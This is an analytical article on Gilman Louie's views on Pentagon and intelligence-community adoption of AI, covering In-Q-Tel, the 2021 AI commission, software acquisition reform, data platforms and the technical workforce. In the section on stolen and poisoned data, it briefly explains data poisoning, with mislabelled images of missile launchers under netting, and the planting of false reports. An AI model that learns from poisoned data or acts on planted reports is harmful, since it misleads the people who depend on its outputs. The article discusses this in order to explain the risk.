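# Gilman Louie on Department of Defense and intelligence community adoption of AI

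## Gilman Louie and the 2021 commission on AI

Gilman Louie (born 1960) is an American venture capitalist and former game designer. He was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that started in 1999 with CIA backing to bring commercial technology to US intelligence agencies. He later served on the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which gave Congress its final report in March 2021. Louie argues that the Department of Defense (DoD) and the intelligence community adopt commercial AI too slowly because they buy software as if it were hardware and have too few people who understand it. The intelligence community consists of the CIA and other US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. DoD has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. AI here mostly means machine learning, in which software learns patterns from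 data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

Louie came to government from video games. He founded his first company, Nexa, in 1981 while a student at San Francisco State University, and merged it with Spectrum Holobyte in 1986. His best-known product was Falcon, a series of F-16 flight simulators that ran from 1984 to 1998, the year Hasbro bought the business. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the transcript of a hearing on March 12, 2021, he says that young enlisted troops already know about AI from the games they play but, in his view, lack the link between those games and what they see at work in DoD.

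### In-Q-Tel

In 1998 the CIA planned a separate firm to find commercial technology that would add to what its own classified research produced. The firm, In-Q-Tel, began in 1999 with about $30 million of federal money. Norman Augustine, a former head of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, led the board, and Louie ran the firm until January 2006. Reinert calls it the first government-sponsored venture capital firm in *In-Q-Tel* (2013), a law review article. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, usually hoping to sell them later for more. In-Q-Tel also takes shares, but its purpose is to get a product to an agency.

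The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA, gathers the agency's technology needs and ranks them for In-Q-Tel. The firm's staff look for a company whose product already comes close to meeting a need, examine the technology and negotiate terms. In-Q-Tel then invests in the company and pays it to adapt the product for the agency. It usually also takes an advisory position on the company's board, which keeps it informed about the business. The agency tests the adapted product, and if the test goes well, the Interface Center guides it into service. The company keeps its other customers, so the government does not have to pay the whole cost of development.

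George Tenet, who ran the CIA when it chartered In-Q-Tel, later wrote that the agency funded the firm and identified the pressing problems, while the firm stayed independent and supplied the technology. In one of his examples, Las Vegas casinos had technology for identifying corrupt card players. The CIA used it in its work on terrorists for link analysis, which traces connections among people. Casinos had their own reasons to pay for such a tool, so the agency could start with one that already worked. In-Q-Tel's most famous investment, made in 2003, was in the mapping company Keyhole, whose technology found wider use outside government. Google bought the company a year later and made its technology the basis of Google Earth.

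In its first five years, all under Louie, the firm reportedly backed more than 75 companies and delivered more than 100 technologies to the CIA. By August 2006, some months after he left, it had reviewed more than 5,800 business plans and invested about $150 million in more than 90 companies. These are respectable figures for a small fund, but they don't show how many people, if any, used each product. The products and their uses are classified, so an outsider cannot easily find out.

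At the 2021 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Mike Rogers asked Louie whether the private sector wanted to work with the government on AI. Louie recalled that in In-Q-Tel's early years, many people had expected it to fail. They asked why a young entrepreneur would cross Sand Hill Road, the Silicon Valley street where venture firms have their offices, to approach an intelligence agency. Plenty did, he said, because they wanted to help protect the country, and those who preferred to stay out were free to do so. Louie ran In-Q-Tel, so he is not a neutral witness, but the volume of business plans supports his account. It rose to two or three times its earlier level after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of that increase must have come from patriotism and some from a search for customers after the dot-com crash, but the numbers don't show how much came from each.

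Getting an agency to use what the firm found was harder. Congress required an outside review almost from the start, and Business Executives for National Security's *Report of the Independent Panel on the CIA In-Q-Tel Venture* (2001) records an assessment of the firm's strategy, structure, technologies and legal basis that ran from January to June 2001. The panel's verdict was favorable overall, but it criticized the CIA more sharply than the firm. The agency had no clear information-technology strategy, gave the firm too little direction and was slow to adopt the program's products. This finding matters more to Louie's later argument than Google Earth does, because the delay persisted at the agency that had asked for the products even though In-Q-Tel had willing companies and adapted products within two years.

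Other critics have pointed to financial conflicts of interest. In-Q-Tel employees could profit from the firm's investments through a co-investment fund, an unusual arrangement for a nonprofit funded mainly by government contracts. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that in 2016 nearly half of the trustees had a financial connection with a company the firm had funded. In-Q-Tel listed 325 investments that year and kept more than 100 of them secret. The people choosing companies therefore sometimes had a stake in the choice, and the public could not check, though none of this proves that the firm chose badly.

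The firm has grown since Louie left, from 64 employees in January 2006 to about 180 today, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). In May 2026 its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told Axios that it would make fewer, bigger investments, in fields such as autonomy and logistics under attack, to get technology into use faster. Around a dozen people left or lost their jobs in the change.

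By then there was also a dispute over who should manage In-Q-Tel. A charter agreement and an annual contract tie the firm to the CIA. In March 2026 Politico reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wanted to bring it under her own office, which oversees all the intelligence agencies. According to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026), which cited the Politico report, the CIA and others objected that the move could disrupt the firm's independence, but it could also give Gabbard's office a better view of how new technology spreads across the agencies and more say in coordinating it. In-Q-Tel has long served agencies besides the CIA, which makes a common manager look reasonable. But its method depends on working closely with an agency that has a problem and will test the solution, and an oversight office has fewer such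 problems of its own.

Events may have settled the matter for now. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that Gabbard would leave on the 19th and that President Trump had picked Bill Pulte to run the office until the Senate confirmed a successor. DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026) reported that Pulte had removed roughly 50 career and political staffers within a week of that date. An office losing staff that quickly seems unlikely to take on an investment firm. When the Pentagon's research and engineering office announced a partnership with In-Q-Tel in October 2026, it named the CIA as the other party, which suggests that the CIA had kept its role with In-Q-Tel.

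That October agreement applies the old method more widely. In-Q-Tel will scout for companies and examine their technology in six areas, including applied AI, and the Pentagon will find a sponsor and a route into service for whatever passes, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). The aim is to bring prototypes to battlefield evaluation within 12 months. Making the buyer responsible for finding a sponsor directly addresses the weakness the 2001 panel found. However, the announcement sets its deadline for evaluation, which is still some way short of a purchase.

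### The commission and its 2025 goal

After In-Q-Tel, Louie co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, which invests in early-stage technology companies. He also contributed to a 2019 study of how DoD buys software for the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon, and co-wrote the board's report on 5G mobile networks, which favored opening military radio frequencies to shared use. President Biden appointed him to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board in May 2022. He co-founded America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund for emerging technologies, and is now its chief executive. He has therefore advised the government on buying from startups while investing in startups, an interest that is relevant when weighing his advice.

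Congress created the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy. It wanted bipartisan advice, covering the whole government, on how to advance AI and related technologies for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, led the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law before the commission finished, contained 13 provisions based on its early recommendations, most of them about the AI workforce.

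The final report of March 2021 was 751 pages long by Schmidt's count and made more than 100 recommendations, with draft legislation attached. Its first part covered defense and security, and its second covered technological competition, mainly with China. The commissioners judged that the government lacked both the organization and the resources to win that competition, and that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster across all their missions.

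They recommended that DoD be "AI-ready by 2025." Work told the House Armed Services Committee that this meant having the foundation in place by 2025 for the widespread integration of AI across the force. The goal is more modest than the slogan suggests, since widespread use itself would come later. Work named four ingredients.

- Leadership from the top. A steering committee of senior defense and intelligence officials would set priorities for emerging technology, and DoD would set itself specific performance goals for AI readiness by the end of fiscal year 2021.
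- Resources and processes. DoD would build a common digital ecosystem, the commission's term for shared cloud, data, trained models, software and computing power open to teams across the department. It would spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. It would also make more use of special routes through acquisition, the rules and steps by which an agency defines a need, obtains money, chooses a supplier and buys.
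- Faster adoption. Congress would create a dedicated fund to carry AI projects across the "valley of death," the gap between a successful prototype and a lasting contract, in which many startups run out of money. DoD would turn to commercial AI first for administration and logistics, and would place development teams with commanders in the field.
- Allies. The United States would promote AI systems that work with those of its partners.

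Work's account contains few figures other than the $8 billion that anyone could check at the end of 2025. He left the performance goals to DoD, so the department would largely set the standard for its own success. Whether it reached the goal therefore depends on how one judges the state of its data and the skills of its staff.

### Who spoke for what

The commissioners divided the subjects among themselves, which matters when identifying Louie's own views. His areas were protecting and building on US advantages in AI, global cooperation, and the analysis of threats and responses to them. In his opening statement at the hearing, he kept to these areas, discussing disinformation, cyberattacks, foreign theft of research, export controls and the screening of foreign investment. He also presented the commission's judgment that intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security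 mission, and its advice that the agencies use AI in everything from collection to analysis. Work presented the defense recommendations, and Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, presented those on the workforce. Other commissioners therefore presented the proposals for the digital ecosystem, the fund for the valley of death and the new career paths for technical staff, although Louie also endorsed them.

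Louie's own views are harder to separate from the commission's in the questions and answers. Asked whether immigrants should have to pass a math and science test, Louie replied that science and technology should be one of the things tested for the visas the commission wanted to offer people with doctorates. When another member pressed him, he said that nobody was advocating a generic test for immigrants, and Schmidt added that the commission took no position. In the written answers that followed the hearing, one long reply about how DoD should divide work between its own staff and private companies appears under Louie's name but relies throughout on "our report." It is good evidence of what the commission recommended and that Louie agreed, but weaker evidence that the ideas were his.

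Louie spoke more for himself on acquisition. Representative James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, asked Schmidt and Louie whether DoD could field AI faster than its normal buying process allowed. Schmidt said he knew many software companies that wanted to work with DoD but could not find a buyer there. Louie said the department had to "acquire software as software, not as hardware," and drew his reasons from the Defense Innovation Board's software study, which was outside the areas the commission had assigned him.

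## Buying commercial AI

Software keeps changing for as long as people use it, because users find faults, attackers find weaknesses, and the work itself shifts. Louie told the House Armed Services Committee that software is therefore "a continual process," while DoD designs its purchases around big systems and "monolithic upgrades." He was referring to block upgrades, in which the department collects many changes and buys them together as a new version. This is reasonable for a ship, which can go into dock every few years, but an AI model goes out of date faster. Its accuracy can fall as soon as the vehicles, languages or tactics it has to process differ from those in its training data, and commercial developers replace their models every few months.

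### Software bought as hardware

Louie's remarks at the hearing were short, and the reasoning behind them comes from a study he had worked on two years earlier. That study, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), was the Defense Innovation Board's response to Congress's request for a review of the rules on software.

They described a linear process in which an agency spends years writing requirements, takes bids, picks a contractor and holds the contractor to those requirements until the product counts as "done." To improve the product, the agency repeats the whole process. The rules date from the Cold War, when the department was buying expensive aircraft carriers, submarines and fighter jets that lasted for decades. Software bought this way often reaches its users after their needs and the enemy's tactics have changed.

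McQuade and colleagues cited Facebook as one example of a better way to release software. The company's engineers put each change through automated tests, then release it to Facebook's own employees, then to 2 percent of users and then to everyone. The cycle can take as little as a few hours, and an emergency stop halts it if something breaks. McQuade and colleagues wanted DoD to get a first version to users within six months and improvements every three months afterwards, but did not ask it to match Facebook's speed.

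Two of their ten main recommendations required new law. One was a separate acquisition pathway for software that would let a program release working code continuously while automated reports kept overseers informed. Congress created such a pathway in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The other concerned what budget officials call the "color of money."

Each appropriation from Congress has a legal category, or color, such as research, procurement or operations, and an agency may spend the money only within that category. This works well enough for a truck, which engineers develop, a factory produces and a depot maintains. But suppose a program office uses an AI model to find vehicles in satellite pictures, and the model starts to miss a new kind of missile launcher. Retraining it could count as maintenance, because it restores the model's accuracy, or as development, because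 it adds an ability, though the engineers would do the same work either way. If the office has only maintenance money left and its lawyers decide the work is development, the office has to find other money or wait for the next budget.

McQuade and colleagues proposed a single budget item for software, covering development, production and upkeep. This would let program managers choose between fixing a fault and adding a feature based on what users needed most. By the 2021 hearing, DoD was testing a similar approach in pilot programs. Louie said that a single color of money, or funding category, was "a start, but it's only a start," because the culture had to change too and the department needed people who knew how to buy software.

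History supports his caution. A Defense Science Board panel led by the computer scientist Fred Brooks had made many of the same points in 1987, and McQuade and colleagues admitted that most of their proposals were old. They also found a few teams, such as the Air Force's Kessel Run, that produced good software under the existing rules, though only with enormous effort. The law evidently allowed more than most program offices attempted, so changing it would not be enough without the staff training that Louie also wanted.

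### What to buy and what to build

In a written reply that appeared under his name after the hearing, Louie answered a question from Representative Seth Moulton by recommending that DoD buy commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products "whenever possible" and pay for government-only software only where COTS products cannot do the job. He argued that the country has a limited number of technical specialists and that DoD should not use them to rebuild what companies already sell. He expected this approach to work best in administration, logistics and maintenance, but accepted that some uses in the field would need specialized products.

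For accounting, personnel and other office work, McQuade and colleagues advised DoD to buy commercial products without modification in nearly all cases, and to change its own procedures if they did not fit the product. For software tied to custom hardware, such as an engine control or a ship's radar, they called for extensive formal testing before use. Under this advice, DoD would usually buy an AI tool that drafts contracts unmodified, but would formally test one that steers a missile. A lot of intelligence work falls between these cases, since an agency can buy a general model but may have to adapt it to secret data. For that work, In-Q-Tel's practice of paying companies to adapt their products seems a better guide than a strict preference for unmodified ones.

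Louie's reply also lists steps from the commission's report for finding products worth buying. DoD would begin with a scouting program, in which its own staff, the intelligence agencies, companies and foreign partners would track new technology. The results would inform a technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, which would rank technologies by the operational problems they could solve and assign resources to them. DoD would then publish an unclassified version so companies could see which problems they might help with. The list ends with the common digital ecosystem. Louie also says in the reply that the government, as the country's largest purchaser of advanced technology, should use its buying power to get new products developed and into use faster.

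A public list of problems would partly answer Schmidt's complaint that software companies could not find a buyer in DoD. Companies would learn from it what to build, but not who would pay for it. That matters to investors, who look for signed contracts as evidence of future revenue, as Berkenstock (2025) explains in *Defense Tech Playbook*, a Hoover Institution guide. The head of a company can sign a contract for later purchases before a product is mature, but the secretary of defense cannot. Buying power may therefore be the most important item in Louie's reply, but it is also the vaguest, because he does not explain how DoD could commit itself early.

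### The valley of death

Suppose a startup finishes a successful pilot of an AI tool with an Army unit in October 2026. It has $9 million in the bank and spends $500,000 a month, so its cash will run out in April 2028. The unit wants to keep the tool, but the pilot's research money has run out and nobody has budgeted for a purchase. The Pentagon has already largely settled its request for fiscal year 2028, so the Army puts the tool into its plan for fiscal year 2029. If Congress passes that budget on time, the money arrives in October 2028, six months after the startup's cash runs out. The startup would need another $3 million to cover the gap. It could also last until then by cutting its spending by a quarter as soon as the pilot ended, but the cuts would probably fall on the engineers who keep the tool up to date.

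According to VC Visionaries, an interview series at Stanford, a defense startup usually has enough cash for 6 to 12 months, while the Pentagon's budget cycle takes two to three years. Separate groups also often write the requirements, buy the product and use it, so a company can please the users and still have no buyer. As the venture capital firm a16z explains to founders, the Pentagon plans its spending in a five-year program that it updates annually, and the plan does not include products that did not exist when it was written.

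Work, who used the phrase "valley of death" at the 2021 hearing, wanted the Pentagon's research and engineering chief to oversee the dedicated AI fund. In the example, $3 million from such a fund would keep the startup in business until October 2028. Someone would still have to choose which pilots to fund, and the fund would sometimes support tools that Congress later declined to buy.

Louie did not use the phrase in his testimony. VC Visionaries' *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley* summarizes an interview in which he discusses how hard it is to fund breakthrough technology for national security. The summary presents In-Q-Tel as a way around the obstacles of traditional defense contracting, but the wording is the site's.

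Some investors think the valley of death is useful. In AFCEA's *Valley of Death Phase Is Necessary*, Gordon Daugherty, who chairs a venture firm in Texas, describes how a shortage of early capital weeds out startups. He is talking about private investors, who can examine each company and turn down the weak ones. The startup in the example passed its test with real users but ran out of money because of a scheduling delay. Such delays favor companies with rich backers or other customers, which may not have the best product.

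### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Official policy has since moved much closer to Louie's position. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* urged the Pentagon to bring in companies new to defense much faster while keeping its ties with established contractors. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the default for software development, including software in weapons.

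Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of acquisition in November 2025. Keely Galloway, a Pentagon adviser who helps lead it, said the aim was to turn an "impenetrable fortress" into a magnet for innovation. According to GovCIO Media's *DOW's Acquisition Overhaul*, the overhaul rests on the belief that managing each program separately has become a strategic liability. Six years earlier, McQuade and colleagues had suggested managing software programs as a portfolio. In January 2026, Hegseth clearly rejected the block upgrade in his "AI-first" memorandum, which directed the department to be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

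It is less clear how much has changed in practice. In *A New Dawn of Defense Acquisition*, a podcast recorded days after the November announcement, staff at the venture firm Shield Capital predicted that the reforms would mean a great deal for startups once the department carried them out. a16z's *DoW Contracting for Startups 101* (April 2026) was more reserved, calling it too early to tell whether the changes were incremental or something more. Both firms would gain if the reforms worked, so a16z's caution deserves some weight.

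In November 2026, the heads of two defense companies, Shield AI and Second Front Systems, still blamed long approvals and outdated systems for keeping new technology from troops, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*. The industry as a whole was not short of private money, as investors had put a record $37.9 billion into defense technology in the third quarter of the year. The Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* describes venture-backed startups as a privately financed reserve for the military, with investors carrying much of the early cost and risk. Tyler Sweatt of Second Front expects pressure from investors for returns to cause a round of mergers within six months.

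Osmonbekov also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The office has no stake in startups, so it is a more credible source than their chief executives. But its figure covers large weapon programs, many of which must have begun well before 2025, so it doesn't show whether DoD now buys software any faster.

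Two former Pentagon officials offer more direct evidence on AI. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the department ran impressive pilots but failed to expand them, and that its new contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic were stuck in experimentation. They objected to an August 2025 decision to move the Pentagon's chief AI office under its research arm, which they feared would make AI look like a research project and slow its budget. Plumb had run that office, so she was partly defending her own work.

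Their best example still supports Louie. In a program to link military command centers, users worked directly with engineers and senior leaders. The program had a first usable version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Before the 2025 reforms, the department could evidently already buy and build software in Louie's way when senior people gave a program enough attention.

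The biggest success for a newer company is the Army's 2026 agreement with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software founded in 2017. The agreement is worth up to $20 billion, though the Army may spend much less. Anduril has plainly crossed the valley of death, but the success of one very well-funded company is weak evidence about the hundreds of others. *Enhancing the Warfighter's Pipeline* (Berkenstock, 2025) pointed out that many still stall between prototype and production. A better test would be whether startups as a group receive a growing share of the department's contract dollars over several years.

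### Who gains, and what delay is for

Besides its chairmen, the 2019 study had four members, including Louie and Trae' Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril. The people who advised DoD to buy more commercial software therefore included some who made money from companies that sell it.

Louie has business interests beyond the two investment firms he co-founded. Alsop Louie Partners' *Gilman Louie* lists him as a board member of several companies, including Maxar Technologies, which sells satellite imagery to the government. America's Frontier Fund has attracted more criticism. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, raised the possibility that the fund would help Eric Schmidt steer public money toward his own investments. In The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023), a fund representative identified only as "Tom"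 says on a recording that a conflict over Taiwan would increase the value of some investments tenfold overnight. Louie did not make that remark, and it has nothing to do with buying software. But at the time he was advising the president and the State Department while running a fund that stood to gain from a crisis.

These interests are a stronger reason to doubt Louie's remedy than his diagnosis. Brooks's panel found much the same faults in 1987, long before venture capitalists took much interest in defense. But the rule to buy commercial products whenever possible sends public money to the kind of company that Louie funds. In his reply to Moulton, he asserts that commercial products save labor and money but gives no figures comparing the cost of buying with the cost of building, so an agency should seek evidence on this point from someone else.

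The rule also risks lock-in, where a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too expensive. McQuade and colleagues wanted DoD to have the source code of software written for it, so that the government could test the code fully and rebuild the program itself. They did not ask for the same access to ordinary commercial code, which Louie would prefer to buy. The supplier of a commercial AI model often keeps control of it and can change it, raise its price or restrict its use. DoD can protect itself by setting standard interfaces, so that one model can replace another, and by keeping at least two suppliers. Very large agreements with one company make that harder, as would the mergers that Sweatt expects.

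Testing is a more serious difficulty. A faulty update does little harm if Facebook shows it to 2 percent of its users, but a faulty update to a targeting system could kill people before anyone reports the problem. McQuade and colleagues allowed for this risk in software tied to weapons, and for other programs they wanted automated tests on every release. Such tests work best when engineers can specify the right answer in advance. Work told the 2021 hearing that with machine learning nobody may know exactly why an algorithm chose an action, which makes it hard to decide what to test. A 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to work this out.

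Some of the delay is also deliberate. McQuade and colleagues conceded that the acquisition system "was intended to make sure that things would not move too quickly." Separate colors of money let Congress see whether it is paying for research or for a purchase, and a new budget line gives it a chance to refuse. In exchange for more freedom, McQuade and colleagues proposed continuous automated reports on cost and performance and a full review of each program within its first 6 to 12 months. Congress would lose some control unless it had people who could read the reports and was willing to cancel programs that did badly. But for most of the two years in the startup example, nobody is examining the tool while the Army waits for a budget. DoD could shorten that wait without giving up any tests.

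## Preparing data and staff to use AI

After an agency buys a model, it still has to give the model its own records to work on. For example, a commercial tool that predicts which Army trucks will break down needs each truck's mileage, repair history and location. If one system lists trucks by serial number and another by unit, someone has to match the records before the tool can combine them. Someone also has to label past breakdowns by cause, get permission to move the data and find a secure computer to run the tool on. The vendor can do little of this alone, because it doesn't know where the Army keeps its records or what they mean.

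### The common digital ecosystem

The commission wanted DoD to do this kind of work once, for many teams, in a common digital ecosystem. Teams would share data, models and computing power, and programmers would have a secure environment for combining them, Work told the House Armed Services Committee. A team that wanted to predict helicopter failures could then reuse the truck team's data on parts, and perhaps its model. DoD had already started a version called the Joint Common Foundation, which Work thought was a good start.

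Even with a more capable model, the Pentagon would still need to prepare its data. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) that without well-labeled, usable data, the Pentagon falls back on poorly structured local datasets and on whatever the model learned in its original training. Developers rarely test what the model learned against national security tasks, he said. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the office's AI tools would succeed unless the department got its "data house in order."

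The closest thing DoD has to the ecosystem is Advana, which the Pentagon's comptroller set up as an accounting tool to track what the department bought and where it went. According to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), senior leaders pushed commanders hard to adopt it. Advana had about 20,000 users within months and more than 72,000 by 2023, and troops used it to coordinate deliveries of munitions to Ukraine. The platform then struggled to handle the demand. In June 2024 the AI office stopped adding to it so that it could strengthen the underlying design, and soon afterwards planned contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years.

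The repair stalled in 2025. The AI office lost two of the platform's top architects and many of their support staff, and in July DoD put the planned contracts on hold. Officials told Defense One that commanders were again keeping data to themselves and that, in isolated cases, people had gone back to making simple requests by phone and email. DoD called claims of dysfunction unfounded. But in January the Department of War memorandum *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) split the program into three parts because the design had grown too complex. The main part became the War Data Platform. In June 2026 Accenture Federal Services won a contract to integrate it, worth up to $821 million over five years.

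The new platform draws on more than 700 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had already worked well in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, when his office connected dozens of new data feeds at commanders' request. The commission had this kind of work in mind, though truck maintenance does not get as much attention as a war. Jensen asked why earlier contracts had not produced an integrated set of data for military planning, and why this one should do better.

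Progress on data catalogs has been slow too. A catalog lists what data an office holds and how others can reach it, so an office needs one before it can share much. DoD required catalogs in May 2021, two months after the commission reported. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth cited that order and told every part of the department to deliver its current catalog within 30 days, which suggests that they had not followed the first order. He also gave offices seven days to justify any refusal of a data request from the AI office.

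### Stolen and poisoned data

At the hearing, Louie talked about data mainly as something to protect. He said adversaries were collecting data on Americans to build profiles of their beliefs, behavior and biological makeup, which they could use to manipulate or coerce individuals. He asked the government to better secure its own databases and called for a national data protection law.

He also warned that adversaries would go from deceiving people to deceiving machines, and would "feed machines disinformation" to make them do the wrong thing. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. For instance, an attacker might add pictures of missile launchers under a certain kind of netting, labeled as trucks. The model could pass its tests, because few test pictures show that netting, and then miss real launchers hidden under it. An attacker can also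 plant false reports where the model will look for information, without changing the model itself.

Storing the department's data in a shared system lets one expert team check it for everyone, but anyone who breaks in can steal from or mislead every team that relies on it. Louie supported both the shared ecosystem and tighter security, but did not explain at the hearing how DoD should balance the two.

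### AI in intelligence work

Louie also wanted intelligence agencies to make more use of open sources, meaning information anyone can obtain, such as news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. AI makes this more practical because no staff could review it all. But an adversary can plant a false story on social media much more easily than in a classified database, so the agencies would have to check the data that goes into their models.

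He also asked for new ways to combine intelligence from different sources, for teams of people and machines, and for more power for science and technology leaders. The commission had earlier backed a chief technology officer for the whole intelligence community, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs*.

Two CIA officials have since described plans similar to Louie's. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reported in January 2026 on a talk by Larry Taxson, who runs delivery of the agency's digital tools, and Israel Soong, its deputy chief AI officer. Taxson wants software to sort the night's intelligence before analysts arrive in the morning. Soong wants AI agents to spot gaps in what the agency knows and propose ways to fill them through collection. That would extend the use of AI from analysis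 to collection, as Louie recommended.

Taxson worried most about what he called plumbing, meaning reliable ways to move data from scattered sites into secure systems. He also feared paying for a thousand custom tools that did roughly the same job. A technology chief with real authority could stop some of that duplication, which is a better argument for Louie's proposal than any Louie gave at the hearing. Both officials warned vendors that a product that works on ordinary networks may not run on classified ones, which are cut off from the internet. This makes the preference for commercial products harder to apply on classified networks.

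### Why technical staff leave

Louie told the hearing that a large number of junior officers were leaving because their seniors did not understand what the new technologies could do. He had heard this in discussions for the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, but gave no figures. He proposed educating senior officers as well as junior ones.

His colleagues put more weight on careers. Schmidt recalled a brilliant young man who analyzed cyberattacks and was due to move to a nontechnical post the following week as part of his normal rotation. Clyburn said that many of the experts the commission first spoke to had since left government because they could not keep working on AI. Louie's written reply is closer to this account than his remarks are, because in it he called the lack of career fields in software development, data science and AI the "most significant hurdle" to building technical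 expertise.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A commander who understood AI might have fought to keep Schmidt's analyst, but the personnel system would probably have moved him anyway. A career field would let him keep doing technical work and still be promoted. Senior leaders who understand AI matter more once the specialists are in place, because those leaders decide whether to use what the specialists build.

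The commission proposed an incentive for senior officers to learn about emerging technology, similar to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which had made experience with the other armed services a condition of promotion to the highest ranks. Officers would earn a certificate through technical posts, courses or fellowships in industry, and critical posts would require the certificate. Louie endorsed the proposal in his reply.

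Louie told Representative Rogers that not every field requires a degree, and that a program of certificates and badges could prepare enlisted teams to work with AI more quickly. Work wanted to identify suitable people by testing recruits for computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. The CIA now offers its officers an AI learning badge, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has three tiers of AI training, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. These programs teach basic knowledge but do not give staff the time or authority to use it.

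Louie wanted the staff who buy technology to learn enough about it to choose among the available types of contract. DoD already had several training programs for them, so he asked it to coordinate the programs, open the courses to all acquisition staff and give them experts to consult. The department has since lost some of the people who could teach their colleagues. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*, three heads of large Air Force acquisition organizations described struggling to cope with the loss of senior and experienced civilians.

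### Foreign talent and a new academy

Louie also wanted to bring in more people from abroad. He argued that talented people prefer open societies, and that China could not match America's top 1 percent in AI and planned instead to apply their discoveries. He proposed wider eligibility for existing visas, because AI moves too fast to identify everyone worth admitting by their publications. He also wanted a route for entrepreneurs who would create jobs in the United States, and a visa for anyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology or another critical field and passed screening.

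Security clearances generally require US citizenship, so most people who received these visas could not work on classified projects soon. They would help companies and universities first, and DoD would benefit later as a customer. The visas would therefore do more to support Louie's plan to buy commercial technology than to relieve the shortage of government staff.

To fill government posts, the commission recommended a Digital Service Academy, a free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work. Work put the initial investment at $40 million. Clyburn said the first class could take up to seven years to graduate. Even if Congress had approved the academy on the day of the hearing, it might have had no graduates before 2028, three years after DoD was supposed to be ready.

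The commission also proposed faster measures. A National Reserve Digital Corps would give students scholarships in return for at least 38 days of government work a year, much as the National Guard uses part-time soldiers. Work was most hopeful about people DoD already employed. Many young service members were great coders, he said, and if the department could identify and assign them, it could reach the 2025 goal before the academy had any graduates.

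### The 2025 goal

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that DoD did not fully know who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs, but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel systems or set a deadline for doing so. It later promised to assign codes to the jobs by September 2026 and finish the related work by March 2027. By September 2025 it had sent the auditors nothing further, and all three of their recommendations remained open, though DoD had partly carried out one. Without these records, DoD cannot tell whether new career paths or certificates help it keep AI specialists.

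DoD missed the goal as Work defined it, because the foundation for widespread use was not in place. At the end of 2025 it was about to break up its main data platform, had not finished identifying its AI staff and was still asking for data catalogs. Stanley said in 2026 that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go." In July 2026 the Navy approved a plan to build a "data-ready, AI-enabled force," according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026).

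The use of AI spread anyway. In December 2025 DoD launched GenAI.mil, which brought commercial models to the desktops of most of its workforce, beginning with Google's Gemini for unclassified work. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports that Stanley said Maven, a system for planning and coordinating operations, helped commanders identify and attack 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. The commission had expected the foundation to come before widespread use. Commercial chatbots partly reversed that order because a general model can summarize a document without connecting to any DoD database, though predicting truck failures still requires the data.

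### The departures of 2025

DoD lost civilian staff in 2025, the year it was supposed to be ready to use AI. Its civilian workforce fell 10.7 percent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported by DefenseScoop (2026). GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that DoD had approved about 53,200 deferred resignations, under a program that encouraged employees to leave, and had hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, but had not consistently analyzed the effects.

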